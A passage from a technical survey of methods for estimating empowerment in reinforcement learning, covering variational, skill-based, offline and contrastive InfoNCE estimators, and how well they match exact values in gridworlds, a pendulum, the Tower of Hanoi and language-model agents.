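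For example, suppose two directions have strengths of 2 and 1, so their floors are at 0.25 and 1. With a total power of 1, the water level $w$ is 1.125, and the directions receive 0.875 and 0.125. The capacity is 1.17 bits, compared with 1.08 for an equal split. With a total power of 0.5, the water level stays below the second floor, so the stronger direction receives all the power. This step takes the place of the source distribution, and a simple search over $w$ solves it exactly.

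The result is the exact capacity of the fitted channel, but it is no longer a lower bound on the empowerment of the real environment. If outcomes are easier for the agent to separate in the fitted channel than in the real environment, the estimate will be too high. The size of the estimate also depends on the learned representation. If the encoder doubled all its coordinates and the decoder halved them, reconstruction would be just as good, but $G$ would double and the estimated capacity would rise even though the environment hadn't changed. The estimates may still rank states usefully, which is enough for an agent that only needs to move towards states with higher values.

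Controllers based on the Gaussian formula normally use one distribution of actions to evaluate empowerment and another to act. *A Unified Framework for Empowerment and Predictive Control* (2026) merges the two.

### Options that respond to feedback

The methods of Mohamed and Rezende and of Zhao and colleagues use open-loop action sequences, which are fixed in advance and can miss much of an agent's control in a noisy world. Suppose the faulty partition sends someone to the wrong room, but they can step back and try once more. They now end up in the wrong room only one time in a hundred, and the mutual information between the intended room and the room reached rises from 0.53 to 0.92 bits. Open-loop methods miss this gain because a fixed sequence cannot include a step that is taken only if the first attempt fails.

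In *Variational Intrinsic Control* (2016), Karol Gregor, Danilo Rezende and Daan Wierstra replaced action sequences with options. An option is a way of behaving that lasts for a while and can respond to what the agent observes. The agent picks an option and follows it to the end, and the decoder then predicts the option from the final state. The channel now runs from options to final states, and the Barber–Agakov bound still applies.

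This first version proved hard to train. The options start as arbitrary labels, and the decoder has to recognise behaviours that are still taking shape. Gregor and his co-authors therefore developed a second version in which the actions themselves play the part of options, which gives the decoder concrete targets. The policy picks each action from what the agent has observed so far. The decoder has the same history plus the final observation, and estimates which action the policy picked. The reward at each step is

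$$r_t = \log \pi^q(a_t \mid \text{history, final observation}) - \log \pi^p(a_t \mid \text{history}),$$

where $\pi^q$ is the decoder and $\pi^p$ is the policy. If the agent turns left or right at a junction with equal probability and the destination reveals which way it went, the reward is 1 bit. If both routes lead to the same place, the destination reveals nothing and the reward is zero.

Later work usually calls options "skills". A skill is a label $z$ that the policy receives as an extra input, so that the same network behaves differently for each label. With $K$ separate skills, the estimate cannot exceed $\log_2 K$ bits, so an agent with fifty skills gets an estimate of at most 5.64 bits, however many outcomes it could bring about.

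Using skills also moves the search for the best source from the skill probabilities to the policy. Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Geometry of Empowerment* that an agent choosing skills with equal probability can still reach maximum empowerment if the skill space is rich enough, because the policy can change what each skill does. In the three-action example, two equally likely skills achieve the full 1 bit if one performs action 1 and the other performs action 2. Neither skill uses action 3, so its weight does not have to be lowered separately. Errors that would have come from an imperfect source now come from an imperfect policy, and the estimate falls short if the agent has not learned the most distinguishable set of skills.

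### Measuring skills without a simulator

To find that best set, a program has to compare many candidate sets of skills, with a suitable decoder for each. A decoder trained on the current skills may fail to recognise slightly different ones, and the program will then undervalue a better set. Skillset Empowerment, an earlier method by Andrew Levy and colleagues, fits the decoder to each candidate set. This gives a tighter bound but may require samples from thousands of candidate policies, so in practice the method needs a simulator.

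Levy, Allievi and Konidaris (2024), in *Latent-Predictive Empowerment*, remove the need for a simulator. They train a model that predicts only a compact vector for the final state, not the full observation. They then score a set of skills by

$$J = \tilde{I}(Z;Z_n) - \mathbb{E}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\xi(z_n\mid a)\,\|\,p_\eta(z_n\mid s_n)\big)\Big].$$

The term $\tilde{I}(Z;Z_n)$ is a Barber–Agakov bound on the information between skills $Z$ and predicted vectors $Z_n$. On its own, it would reward skills for using different actions even if those actions had the same result. The divergence corrects this by comparing $p_\xi$, the vector predicted from the actions, with $p_\eta$, the vector an encoder produces from the real final state.

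The four-door hallway shows how the correction works, with simple labels in place of vectors. Suppose four equally likely skills each use a different door, and the model gives every door its own label. The information term is then 2 bits. But doors C and D lead to the same room, so the encoder can do no better there than give each of their labels a probability of one half. This subtracts 1 bit whenever the person uses C or D, or half a bit on average, so the score is 1.5 bits, which is the true mutual information between the choice of door and the final state.

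Levy and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the set of skills that maximizes this score also maximizes the mutual information between skills and states. One assumption is that some set of skills would let the decoder identify every skill as sharply as possible. They consider this more realistic when the range of skills is small.

In one test by Levy and colleagues, a random process moves the agent to the corresponding point in one of four rooms after every action, and the agent can carry an object. The new method learned skills that reached 8.6 nats (about 12.4 bits), while Skillset Empowerment reached 8.7 nats with a perfect simulator. Two versions of Skillset Empowerment that learned their own models reached only 1.8 and 2.4 nats. But the new method's skills are fixed action sequences, so the agent can't adjust its actions to what it observes along the way, as options were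 meant to allow. Levy and colleagues acknowledge that this can limit the method to short horizons, particularly in very random environments.

### Estimates from recorded data

In most of these methods, the agent tries out or simulates its skills or action sequences while the estimator learns. Recorded data often come from someone else's behaviour, with no label for the intended skill. Garg, Myers and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration*, estimate the agent's maximum influence from such recordings alone. They note that earlier methods that could learn from other behaviour measured the current policy's influence, which can be far below the maximum.

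For each skill, their method learns an occupancy distribution, which describes where the agent is likely to be at a random future time if it follows that skill. A single recorded transition can contribute to this, because the occupancy from one state is a mixture of that state and the occupancy from the next. The recording supplies the next state, and the learned policy determines what would follow. Training also adjusts the policy so that different skills lead to more distinguishable futures, with a penalty that keeps its actions close to the recorded ones. The estimate is

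$$\hat{\mathcal{E}}(s) = \log K + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbb{E}_{x\sim d_k}\!\left[\log \frac{d_k(x)}{d_1(x)+\dots+d_K(x)}\right],$$

where $K$ is the number of skills and $d_k(x)$ is the occupancy of a future state $x$ when the agent starts in $s$ and follows skill $k$. By Bayes' rule, the fraction is the probability that skill $k$ led to $x$. The formula therefore has the same form as the Barber–Agakov bound, with the occupancy distributions doing the decoder's job.

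Garg and colleagues used 50 skills and, like Jung and colleagues, added a little noise so that skills with almost identical paths would not count as completely distinct. They could not compute true empowerment in their environments, so they checked whether maps of the estimates looked sensible. In a maze, the estimates were highest at junctions and lower in dead ends. The estimates also dropped sharply at the entrances to teleporters that send the agent to a random place.

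The formula would give a lower bound on skill-based empowerment if the learned occupancy distributions were correct, because the learned skills may not be the best ones. But the program samples future states from the same distributions it uses to score them, so the final calculation doesn't check them against real outcomes. If the distributions make the skills look easier to tell apart than they are, the estimate can be too high.

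## How do contrastive estimators work?

A contrastive estimator learns to distinguish the future that followed an action from futures drawn from other situations. It trains a critic to score how well a state, an action and a possible future state fit together. Because the critic only compares candidates, it doesn't have to model the probability of a whole image. Empowerment via Successor Representations, a method introduced in 2024, uses this approach to estimate how much a person's actions influence the future, and rewards an assistant for increasing that influence.

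### The InfoNCE loss

The mutual information between a state $s$ and action $a$, taken together, and a future state $g$ is the average logarithm of the ratio $p(g\mid s,a)/p(g)$. This ratio measures how much more likely that future is after this state and action than overall. Both probabilities are hard to learn when states are images. Van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, introduced the InfoNCE loss, which trains a model to learn the ratio without learning either probability. They point out that an image may contain thousands of bits of information, while a label with 1,024 possible values contains only ten. A model that has to predict every pixel uses much of its capacity on detail unrelated to the label.

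Training is a repeated guessing game.

1. Take a recorded state and action, and a future state $g_1$ that followed them.
2. Add $N-1$ other future states, picked at random from all the recordings.
3. Score each candidate with the critic $f$, and turn the scores into probabilities by dividing each $e^{f}$ by the sum of them all.
4. Adjust the critic to raise the probability it gives to the true future.

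The loss is the average penalty for giving the true future a low probability:

$$\mathcal{L}_N = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\ln \frac{e^{f(s,a,g_1)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{f(s,a,g_j)}}\right].$$

Bayes' rule gives the best possible guess. If candidate $i$ is the true future, it came from $p(g\mid s,a)$ and all the others came from $p(g)$. The probability of this is proportional to $p(g_i\mid s,a)$ times the product of $p(g_l)$ over the other candidates. Dividing by the product of $p(g_l)$ over all the candidates leaves

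$$P(i \text{ is the true future}) = \frac{r_i}{\sum_j r_j}, \qquad r_i = \frac{p(g_i\mid s,a)}{p(g_i)}.$$

A critic therefore guesses as well as possible if $e^{f}$ equals the ratio $r$.

In the hallway with the faulty partition, the person uses doors B and C equally often and ends up in the wrong room one time in ten. They enter each room half the time overall, so the ratio is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 for the right room and 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 for the wrong one. If the batch contains each room once, the best critic gives the right room a probability of 1.8/2, or 0.9. The base-2 logarithms of the ratios are 0.85 and −2.32. Their average, weighted by how often each result occurs, is 0.53 bits, the true mutual information.

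Averaging the scores this way gives the right answer only if the scores equal the log ratios. Van den Oord and his co-authors use the loss instead, and show that the mutual information is at least $\ln N - \mathcal{L}_N$. In the hallway, the best critic gives a bound of 0.27 bits with two candidates and 0.41 bits with four, and the bound approaches 0.53 bits as the batch grows. The bound can never exceed $\ln N$, which is a problem in large environments. *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* (2025) attributes the shortfall to the loss, which targets a generalised form of the Jensen–Shannon divergence (another measure of the difference between two distributions) rather than mutual information.

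### What the loss leaves undetermined

The guesses depend only on the differences between scores in a batch. All the candidates in a batch share the same state and action, so adding 5 to every score changes none of the probabilities. The best critic is therefore

$$f^*(s,a,g) = \ln\frac{p(g\mid s,a)}{p(g)} + c(s,a),$$

where the offset $c(s,a)$ can be any function of the state and action. *Probabilistic Variational Contrastive Learning* (2025) gives the same form for contrastive learning in general, with an offset that depends only on the variable the candidates share.

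The offset can lead to wrong decisions. *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which uses critics to train agents to reach goals, warns that the action with the highest score may not be the one most likely to reach the goal. In the hallway, the correct scores for the room behind door B are 0.85 bits if the person takes B and −2.32 bits if they take C. An offset of 4 bits for door C raises the second score to 1.68 bits, so the critic wrongly ranks C above B with no increase in its loss.

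As one remedy, the 2022 paper adds a penalty during training. Without an offset, the ratio averages 1 over randomly chosen futures, because the probabilities $p(g\mid s,a)$ sum to one. The penalty uses the logarithm of the sum of $e^{f}$ over a batch of random futures, and pushes the offset towards the same value for every state and action.

Another remedy is to train the critic in both directions. Myers, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Temporal Distances*, combine the loss above with a backward loss, in which the critic sees one future and has to pick the state and action that led to it. The forward loss tolerates an offset that depends on the state and action but not on the future. The backward loss tolerates one that depends on the future but not on the state and action. Only a constant meets both conditions, so with a large batch the best critic is

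$$f^*(s,a,g) = \ln\frac{p(g\mid s,a)}{C\,p(g)},$$

where $C$ is a single unknown number. This two-way version is called symmetrised InfoNCE.

### Empowerment via Successor Representations

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* applies symmetrised InfoNCE to recordings of a person and an assistant acting together, to estimate how much the person's actions affect what happens later. At each step, the person takes an action $a^H$ and the assistant takes an action $a^R$.

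For each recorded step, the method picks a future state from later in the same recording. The number of steps ahead, $K$, is random and follows a geometric distribution:

$$P(K=k) = (1-\gamma)\,\gamma^k, \qquad k = 0, 1, 2, \dots$$

If $\gamma$ is 0.9, the future state lies nine steps ahead on average, and about half of the draws are six steps ahead or fewer. The designer chooses $\gamma$ instead of a fixed horizon. The person and assistant keep acting as usual in the meantime, so the future state also depends on those later actions.

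Neural networks then produce three representations, each a vector of 100 numbers:

- $\phi(s,a^R,a^H)$ represents the current state and both actions.
- $\phi'(s,a^R)$ represents the current state and the assistant's action, leaving out the person's.
- $\psi(g)$ represents the future state.

A successor representation describes a state by the states likely to follow it, which is where the method gets its name. The critic's score is the inner product of two vectors, which means multiplying their matching entries and adding up the results. Training uses two symmetrised InfoNCE losses. One matches $\phi$ with the futures that followed, and the other does the same for $\phi'$. At the optimum,

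$$\phi(s,a^R,a^H)^{\top}\psi(g) = \ln\frac{P(g\mid s,a^R,a^H)}{C_1\,P(g)}, \qquad \phi'(s,a^R)^{\top}\psi(g) = \ln\frac{P(g\mid s,a^R)}{C_2\,P(g)}.$$

The score from $\phi$ alone would overstate the person's influence, because it compares each future with futures from every recorded situation. Suppose the recordings cover two buildings, each with its own hallway and two rooms, and all four rooms occur equally often. In one building, a broken partition sends people to either room with equal probability, whichever door they use. Each of that building's rooms then has a probability of 0.5 after any door, compared with 0.25 overall. The ratio of 2 would give a score of 1 bit, which reflects only which building the person is in, since their choice of door makes no difference.

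Subtracting the two scores removes this effect, because the state contributes equally to both:

$$\big(\phi(s,a^R,a^H)-\phi'(s,a^R)\big)^{\top}\psi(g) = \ln\frac{P(g\mid s,a^R,a^H)}{P(g\mid s,a^R)} + \ln\frac{C_2}{C_1}.$$

In the building with the broken partition, both ratios are 2, so the log ratio on the right is zero. If the partition misdirects people only one time in ten, the ratio for the right room is 3.6 with the person's action and 2 without it. Dividing 3.6 by 2 gives 1.8, as in the single hallway. The average of the log ratio over the recorded actions and futures is the mutual information between the person's action and the future state.

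### Which quantity the method estimates

The method estimates effective empowerment, because both the actions and the futures come from how the person actually behaves. If the person always takes door B, the estimate is zero apart from the constant, even if door C is open. The 2024 paper presents this as an advantage, because the assistant concentrates on states the person seems to want to reach. But the assistant gets no credit for unlocking a door that the person never tries.

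The estimate covers one action at a time, so the true value in any state cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of actions. The grid agent of 2005 has five actions, so its one-step limit is 2.32 bits, while its five-step empowerment is 5.93 bits.

Both $\phi$ and $\phi'$ also include the assistant's action, which the paper's definition of empowerment does not. When the researchers left it out, the assistant learned much less well, especially with more obstacles to move. They suggest that including the action reduces noise in the estimate. Including it also changes the quantity being estimated. Suppose the assistant secretly tosses a coin each time and, on heads, swaps the rooms that doors B and C lead to. The person cannot influence which room they reach, so the mutual information in the paper's definition is zero. Once the assistant's action is known, however, the door determines the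 room, so the method would estimate 1 bit. More generally, if the person and assistant choose independently in each state, including the assistant's action can raise the true value but never lower it.

### Using the estimate as a reward

The assistant's reward at each step is the difference between the two scores:

$$r = \big(\phi(s,a^R,a^H)-\phi'(s,a^R)\big)^{\top}\psi(g).$$

The program records the person and assistant acting together, updates the three representations, and then updates the assistant's policy with soft actor-critic, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. It repeats this cycle until training converges. Reinforcement learning lets the assistant make moves that give the person more influence later, such as shifting an obstacle before the person reaches it. A version that considered only the immediate reward did far worse.

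Each reward is noisy because it depends on a single sampled future. In the hallway with the faulty partition, the reward is 0.85 bits when the person ends up in the right room and −2.32 bits when they do not, ignoring the constant. The paper also derives a formula that averages over futures, assuming the vectors $\psi(g)$ are normally distributed, but this version worked less well in practice.

The constant $\ln(C_2/C_1)$ remains in the reward because the two scores come from separately trained critics. Myers and colleagues avoid this problem in their measure of distance between states by subtracting two scores from the same critic, which cancels $C$. The constant is usually harmless. If every episode has the same number of steps, it changes the total reward of every policy by the same amount, so the assistant's best policy stays the same. If the assistant could end an episode early, a positive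 constant would reward it for prolonging the task and a negative one for cutting it short.

With only the forward loss, a difference between two arbitrary functions, $c_1(s,a^R,a^H)-c_2(s,a^R)$, would replace the constant. The assistant could then get more reward by steering towards states where this difference is large, whether or not the person had any influence there. Symmetrising the loss prevents this at the optimum. Real networks only approximate the optimum, and they keep changing while the assistant learns, so some error that varies from state to state is likely to remain. Rarely visited states have the fewest examples to correct it.

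Because the constant is unknown, the estimate also cannot be read as a number of bits. *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* concludes that a critic trained with InfoNCE cannot be plugged directly into the formula for mutual information, and proposes a modified loss that learns the exact ratio. The assistant doesn't need the exact value, since it only needs to know which states are better. But the constant makes it hard to interpret the 2024 paper's observation that, in a gridworld, the estimated mutual information quickly became positive during training and stayed positive. True mutual information is never negative, and the constant can shift the estimate in either direction, so a positive estimate is weak evidence of accuracy.

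### Mutual information and the largest divergence

The 2024 paper also gives a geometric account of its objective, and proves a theorem that links the objective to the person's reward under certain assumptions. In the geometric picture, each action is a point that represents the distribution of future states it leads to. The points form the corners of a shape, and a person with more influence has a larger shape. Remark 3.1 in the paper makes this precise by equating the mutual information with the largest divergence between any action's distribution and the average distribution:

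$$I(a;g\mid s) = \max_a D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\rho(g\mid s,a)\,\|\,\rho(g\mid s)\big),$$

where $\rho$ is the distribution of the future state at the random time $K$.

The paper applies this to any policy, but it holds only when the person's action probabilities achieve the channel's capacity. Mutual information is the weighted average of the divergences, so it equals the largest divergence only if every action the person uses has that divergence. This is the condition for optimal action probabilities in the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm.

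For other behaviour, the two sides of the identity can differ greatly. Suppose the partition works properly and the person uses door B nine times in ten and door C the rest of the time. The divergence is $\log_2(1/0.9)$, or 0.15 bits, for door B and $\log_2 10$, or 3.32 bits, for door C. The mutual information is 0.47 bits, while the largest divergence is more than three times the channel's capacity of 1 bit. So the picture of a shape whose size measures influence describes empowerment but not effective empowerment. The estimator doesn't use the identity, so this mistake doesn't affect its results.

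### Experiments with simulated people

The researchers tested the method with a simulated person. Their first environment was a gridworld from Du and colleagues, in which the person tries to reach a goal and the assistant can move obstacles one step at a time. The original task had two obstacles, and the researchers added versions with five, seven and ten.

The main comparison was with AvE, the method of Du and colleagues. As a proxy for empowerment, AvE simulates random actions by the person and measures the variance of the final states. With two obstacles, both methods eventually earned the person a similar reward, although the contrastive method learned more slowly. With more obstacles, the contrastive method earned much more, and AvE did worse than an assistant that acted at random. Two methods that infer the person's goal or reward also failed on all but the easiest version.

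Overcooked is a cooperative cooking game in which players carry ingredients and dishes around a kitchen. The simulated person was a policy trained to imitate recorded play, a method called behavioural cloning. The table gives the reward on three kitchen layouts for assistants trained by each method, with the paper's margins of uncertainty.

| Layout | Empowerment via Successor Representations | Reward inference | AvE | Random actions |
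|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.00 ± 5.37 | 60.33 ± 0.26 | 36.71 ± 1.71 | 59.36 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.40 ± 0.69 | 5.96 ± 0.20 | 5.69 ± 0.93 | 6.02 |
| Cramped Room | 91.33 ± 4.08 | 39.24 ± 0.35 | 5.13 ± 1.31 | 69.26 |

The contrastive method had the highest score on every layout. AvE was a weak competitor in the Cramped Room, where the contrastive method led it by a very wide margin. Acting at random beat AvE on all three layouts and clearly beat reward inference in the Cramped Room. The contrastive method scored 21 per cent higher than random actions in Asymmetric Advantages, 40 per cent higher in the Coordination Ring and 32 per cent higher in the Cramped Room. The Coordination Ring result averages only five training runs.

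In the Coordination Ring, the assistant learned to wait until the person had put an onion in an empty pot and then add a second onion to it, even though another pot was nearly full. The researchers interpret this as following the person's lead so that the person's action has more effect. Someone who wanted a meal quickly might have preferred help with the fuller pot.

These scores are only indirect evidence that the estimates are accurate. The reward also depends on whether increasing effective empowerment helps this particular person and on how well the reinforcement learning algorithm works. An inaccurate estimate can still train a good assistant if it ranks the important states correctly. In the gridworld, a crude measure of whether obstacles had boxed the person in might have been enough. The comparison with AvE has a similar limitation, because the two methods measure different quantities.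 The contrastive method may have done better because effective empowerment suited these tasks better, rather than because its estimates were more accurate.

In the smaller gridworlds, the researchers could have calculated the true effective empowerment and compared it with the estimate. A person and two identical obstacles have only 6,900 possible arrangements on a 5 × 5 grid, and the person's policy was a program the researchers could query. The paper reports no such comparison, but Song and colleagues later made one for language-model agents.

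## How close do the estimates come where the exact value is known?

Researchers have checked estimates of empowerment against exact or directly computed values in a few small environments, including rooms on a grid, a pendulum and the Tower of Hanoi. The better estimators ranked the states in nearly the right order, but their values were often wrong by a sizeable fraction.

For an assistant that steers towards the state with the highest estimate, the order of the estimates matters more than their values, and which state comes first matters most. Suppose three states have true values of 1, 2 and 3 bits. Estimates of 1, 2.9 and 2.8 bits are fairly close, but they lead the assistant to pick the second state instead of the third. A rank correlation, which equals 1 when two orderings are identical, can stay close to 1 despite this mistake. With 14 states, swapping the top two lowers it only to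 0.996.

### Rooms on a grid

Mohamed and Rezende tested their variational estimator on three layouts: a large room, a cross-shaped room and a pair of rooms. None had more than 400 states, so they could compute the exact five-step empowerment of every cell with the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm. Their estimator received only 20 × 20 images of the same layouts. The exact and estimated maps both peaked at the centre of the large room, at the centre of the cross, and near the doors in the two-room layout.

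The best state is easy to find in the large room. If moves are deterministic, every cell at least five steps from the walls has an empowerment of 5.93 bits, the same as on an endless grid. If the room filled the whole 20 × 20 grid, 100 of its 400 cells would share this maximum. The best state is harder to find in the other two layouts because fewer cells come close to the maximum.

For the two-room layout, Mohamed and Rezende also compared the values and found a correlation of 1.00 between exact and estimated empowerment, with an R² (a measure of fit) of 0.90. A correlation of 1.00 means that the points lie almost perfectly on a straight line, but the line can have any upward slope and any starting height. The square of this correlation would be at least 0.99, so R² probably measures how far the estimates are from the exact values. If so, the typical error was about a third of the standard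 deviation of the exact values. The estimates ranked the cells almost perfectly but had a consistent error of scale or level. One possible cause is the factor $\beta$ in their method, which rescales every estimate.

For rooms with movable boxes, Mohamed and Rezende compared their maps with earlier ones by Salge and colleagues rather than with exact values. Both sets of maps had low values around a fixed box and high values near a movable one. An exact check may have been possible here too. In a deterministic world, a program could have tried all 3,125 action sequences from each state and counted the results.

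### The pendulum

Zhao and colleagues compared their Gaussian-channel estimator with four methods based on variational bounds. Two were estimators, one by Mohamed and Rezende and the other by Karl and colleagues, and two were methods for discovering skills. In the simpler environment, a ball moves around a two-dimensional box and has the most freedom at the centre. All five methods produced maps with high values in the middle and low values near the walls.

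The second environment was a pendulum that the agent controls by applying a twisting force. Empowerment is highest when the pendulum balances upright, because gravity then helps the agent reach other states. Only Zhao and colleagues' estimator and Karl and colleagues' method produced maps that resembled the reference. Zhao and colleagues' map was still close to the reference when the input was 64 × 64 images instead of the angle and speed. Mohamed and Rezende's method, which had ranked the grid cells almost perfectly, did not assign a high value to the upright position.

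The reference for the pendulum is less exact than the one for the grid. Zhao and colleagues considered three short time steps, approximated the motion as linear around zero force, added Gaussian noise, and computed the capacity of the resulting channel. The result is exact only for this simplified problem. It also favors their own estimator, which fits a Gaussian channel and applies the same capacity formula. A variational method could differ from the reference partly because it makes different assumptions.

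Zhao and colleagues normalised the maps, because the methods' outputs were on different scales, and then compared them by eye. The comparison therefore doesn't measure accuracy in bits or quantify the agreement in ranking. They also measured how much each method's average estimate varied over ten training runs. Their own method's estimate varied least, which shows that it is repeatable but not that it is accurate.

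Zhao and colleagues also trained a controller on each of three estimators: their own, Mohamed and Rezende's, and Karl and colleagues'. All three controllers kept the ball near the centre of the box, but only the one trained on Zhao and colleagues' estimator consistently balanced the pendulum. The controller trained on Karl and colleagues' estimator failed even though that estimator had produced a map of roughly the right shape. The map may have ranked neighbouring states incorrectly, which matters because a controller moves in small steps. Zhao and colleagues describe their own map as smoother and more discerning. The controller's training could also have caused the failure.

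### Estimating empowerment from text

The most thorough recent test is of EELMA (Estimating Empowerment of Language Model Agents), which Song and colleagues presented at ICML 2026. EELMA estimates the effective empowerment of an agent that reads descriptions of its situation and writes its actions as text. The same state can be described in many ways, such as "the agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2", which a program that compares strings would treat as different states.

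EELMA adapts the contrastive method from *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*. A pretrained text encoder turns each observation and action into a vector, and a small trainable network compresses the vector to 32 numbers. Two further networks, $\phi$ and $\psi$, produce the representations that the critic compares. If $z_o$, $z_a$ and $z_{o_*}$ are the vectors for the current observation, the action and a later observation, the estimate is

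$$\hat{\mathcal{E}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\phi(z_o,z_a)^{\top}\psi(z_{o_*}) - \phi(z_o)^{\top}\psi(z_{o_*})\big].$$

As in the earlier method, subtracting the second score should leave only the effect of the action.

Song and colleagues train both scores with the forward InfoNCE loss only. Each score can therefore contain an arbitrary offset, and the estimate is accurate only if the offsets roughly cancel on average. They acknowledge this and state that the offsets vanish at the optimum as the number of comparison examples grows. The loss does not guarantee that, because adding such an offset leaves it unchanged however many examples there are. Each score's loss gives a lower bound on mutual information, but the difference between the two scores is not a bound, so the estimate can be too high or too low.

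### Two games

In the first game, the agent moved around a 5 × 5 grid with four boxes. Song and colleagues used three scenarios: immovable boxes enclosed the agent, immovable boxes left it a way out, or movable boxes enclosed it. The second game was the Tower of Hanoi, with four disks on three rods and 81 possible configurations. The researchers collected 800 trajectories, or recorded playthroughs, using GPT-4o-mini in the grid and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the Tower of Hanoi.

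The reference value was effective empowerment, not capacity. To compute it, Song and colleagues counted how often each action in each state led to each later state, then calculated the mutual information from these frequencies. Their counts used the true positions of the agent, boxes and disks, while EELMA used only the text.

EELMA reproduced the main differences between states. Its estimates were lowest when fixed boxes trapped the agent between two squares, higher when there was a way out, and highest when the agent could move the boxes. In the Tower of Hanoi, configurations with disks spread over several rods scored higher than those with all the disks on one rod, which allow fewer moves. Moves that changed the state also scored higher than invalid moves.

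The rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94 measure how closely the estimated and exact orderings agree, but they may rest on few comparisons. Song and colleagues merged Hanoi configurations that differ only in which rod is which, reducing the 81 configurations to 14 groups. They don't separately report how often EELMA identified the best state, or how much empowerment an assistant would lose by relying on EELMA's top choice.

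### Errors in bits

To test EELMA on more varied language, Song and colleagues had a small language model reword the descriptions. The table shows each method's average estimate and root-mean-square error. This error is the square root of the average squared difference from the direct value, so large mistakes count for more. All figures are in bits.

| Method and type of text | Grid: average | Grid: error | Hanoi: average | Hanoi: error |
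|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct counting, fixed format (reference) | 0.134 | – | 0.295 | – |
| EELMA, fixed format | 0.149 | 0.056 | 0.223 | 0.158 |
| Direct counting, paraphrased | 0.011 | 0.302 | 0.082 | 0.438 |
| EELMA, paraphrased | 0.155 | 0.048 | 0.025 | 0.127 |

The errors are small in absolute terms but large relative to the values. With fixed-format text, EELMA's typical error was 42 per cent of the average direct value in the grid and 54 per cent in the Tower of Hanoi. Its average estimate was closer because some errors cancelled out, at 11 per cent too high in the grid and 24 per cent too low in the Tower of Hanoi.

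The direct method failed on paraphrased text. If a description appears only once, the recordings contain only one action for it. With no uncertainty about the action, the estimated mutual information between action and result is zero. EELMA avoided this problem in the grid, where its error was slightly smaller with paraphrased text than with the fixed format.

The Hanoi results for paraphrased text contradict each other. EELMA's average of 0.025 bits is 0.27 bits below the reference, yet the reported root-mean-square error is only 0.127 bits. A root-mean-square error cannot be smaller than the average error over the same states, so both figures can be right only if they weight the states differently or come from different runs. Song and colleagues describe EELMA as robust to paraphrasing in both games in the main text, but report in an appendix that it degraded substantially in the Tower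 of Hanoi. The paraphrases may be partly responsible, because one published example calls the four disks "quadruple", "third", "pair" and "first".

EELMA's accuracy also depended on the text encoder. On the paraphrased grid task, the error ranged from 0.034 to 0.054 bits across three encoders, and the smallest encoder was the most accurate. For one encoder, the error was 0.107 bits when the researchers left it unchanged and 0.056 bits when they trained a small set of added weights. When they retrained some or all of the encoder's original weights, training collapsed.

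In another test, the researchers asked the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge empowerment from a definition and a summary of the recorded moves. They report that its answers were 10 to 25 times too high, while EELMA's errors were between 0.7 and 28 per cent. The comparison is unfair to Gemini because the prompt defined empowerment as channel capacity and asked for a score from 0 to 10, but the researchers compared the answers with effective empowerment in bits.

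### Errors in the reference

The direct values are themselves estimates, because they come from a limited number of recorded moves. Counting tends to overstate mutual information when data are scarce. In the hallway with a partition that sends people to either room at random, the choice of door has no influence, so the true value is zero. Suppose the recordings contain two visits, one through door B and one through door C. Half the time, the visits end in different rooms, so the door appears to determine the room and the estimate is 1 bit. The other half of the time, the estimate is zero, so the average is half a bit.

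The direct values are therefore likely to be too high in rarely visited states, which could partly explain why EELMA's estimates appear too low in the Tower of Hanoi. Song and colleagues could have reduced this problem by using the rules of the games to determine the result of every move, and the recordings only to estimate how often the agent chose each action.

### The gap below the maximum

Song and colleagues also compared effective empowerment with the maximum computed by the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm as the games became harder. They increased the number of boxes in a 4 × 4 grid from four to seven, and Hanoi disks from three to five. In both games, effective empowerment fell relative to the maximum, and the agents' average reward also fell.

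This gap arose because the agents used less of the influence available to them, so even a perfect estimate of effective empowerment would have moved further below the maximum. The estimates also changed when Song and colleagues modified only the agent, leaving the game and what a player could do in it the same. Removing the instruction to reason step by step lowered the estimate from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in a 4 × 4 grid with six boxes, and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the Tower of Hanoi. Letting the agent remember three previous steps raised the Hanoi estimate from about 0.3 to 0.4 bits.

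The maximum was also an estimate. Song and colleagues estimated the probabilities of future states from sampled moves before running the algorithm, and the search for the best source distribution can fit chance patterns in such samples. They also used sampled moves in place of the agent's own later choices. If the agent follows its first move with a consistent plan, that move may be easier to infer from future states than it would be after random moves, so the agent's effective empowerment could in principle exceed this "maximum".

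### The size of the tested worlds

All these worlds are tiny. Two numbers, an angle and a speed, fully describe the pendulum's state, and the largest version of the Tower of Hanoi has 243 configurations. For the four-disk version used to compare agents, Song and colleagues collected 800 trajectories, about ten per configuration.

In the grid scenarios with fixed boxes, the agent has at most 21 squares to stand on. When the boxes can move, one agent and four interchangeable boxes have 265,650 possible arrangements on a 5 × 5 grid, although the agent may not be able to reach all of them from a given start. Many of these arrangements probably appear rarely or never in the recordings, so the direct values are probably least reliable in the largest world that Song and colleagues used to check EELMA.

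## What happens to the estimates in large environments?

Empowerment is harder to estimate in a large environment. If actions carry a lot of information about the future, the data needed to confirm this can grow exponentially with the amount of information. If they carry little, their effect can be hard to detect among everything else that shapes the future. The estimates also depend on modelling choices, such as how much two outcomes must differ to count as distinct.

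### Limits on large values

Suppose a person can set twenty independent switches, each on or off. There are about a million possible settings, so the person's empowerment is 20 bits. The bound from the InfoNCE loss, the guessing game that trains a contrastive critic, cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of candidates in a batch. With 256 candidates it stops at 8 bits, even if the critic is perfect. Reaching 20 bits would take a batch of at least 1,048,576. Song and Ermon (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators*, point out that the number of critic evaluations grows with the square of the batch size, so one such batch would need about a trillion. (Jiaming Song is not the Jinyeop Song who led the work on EELMA.)

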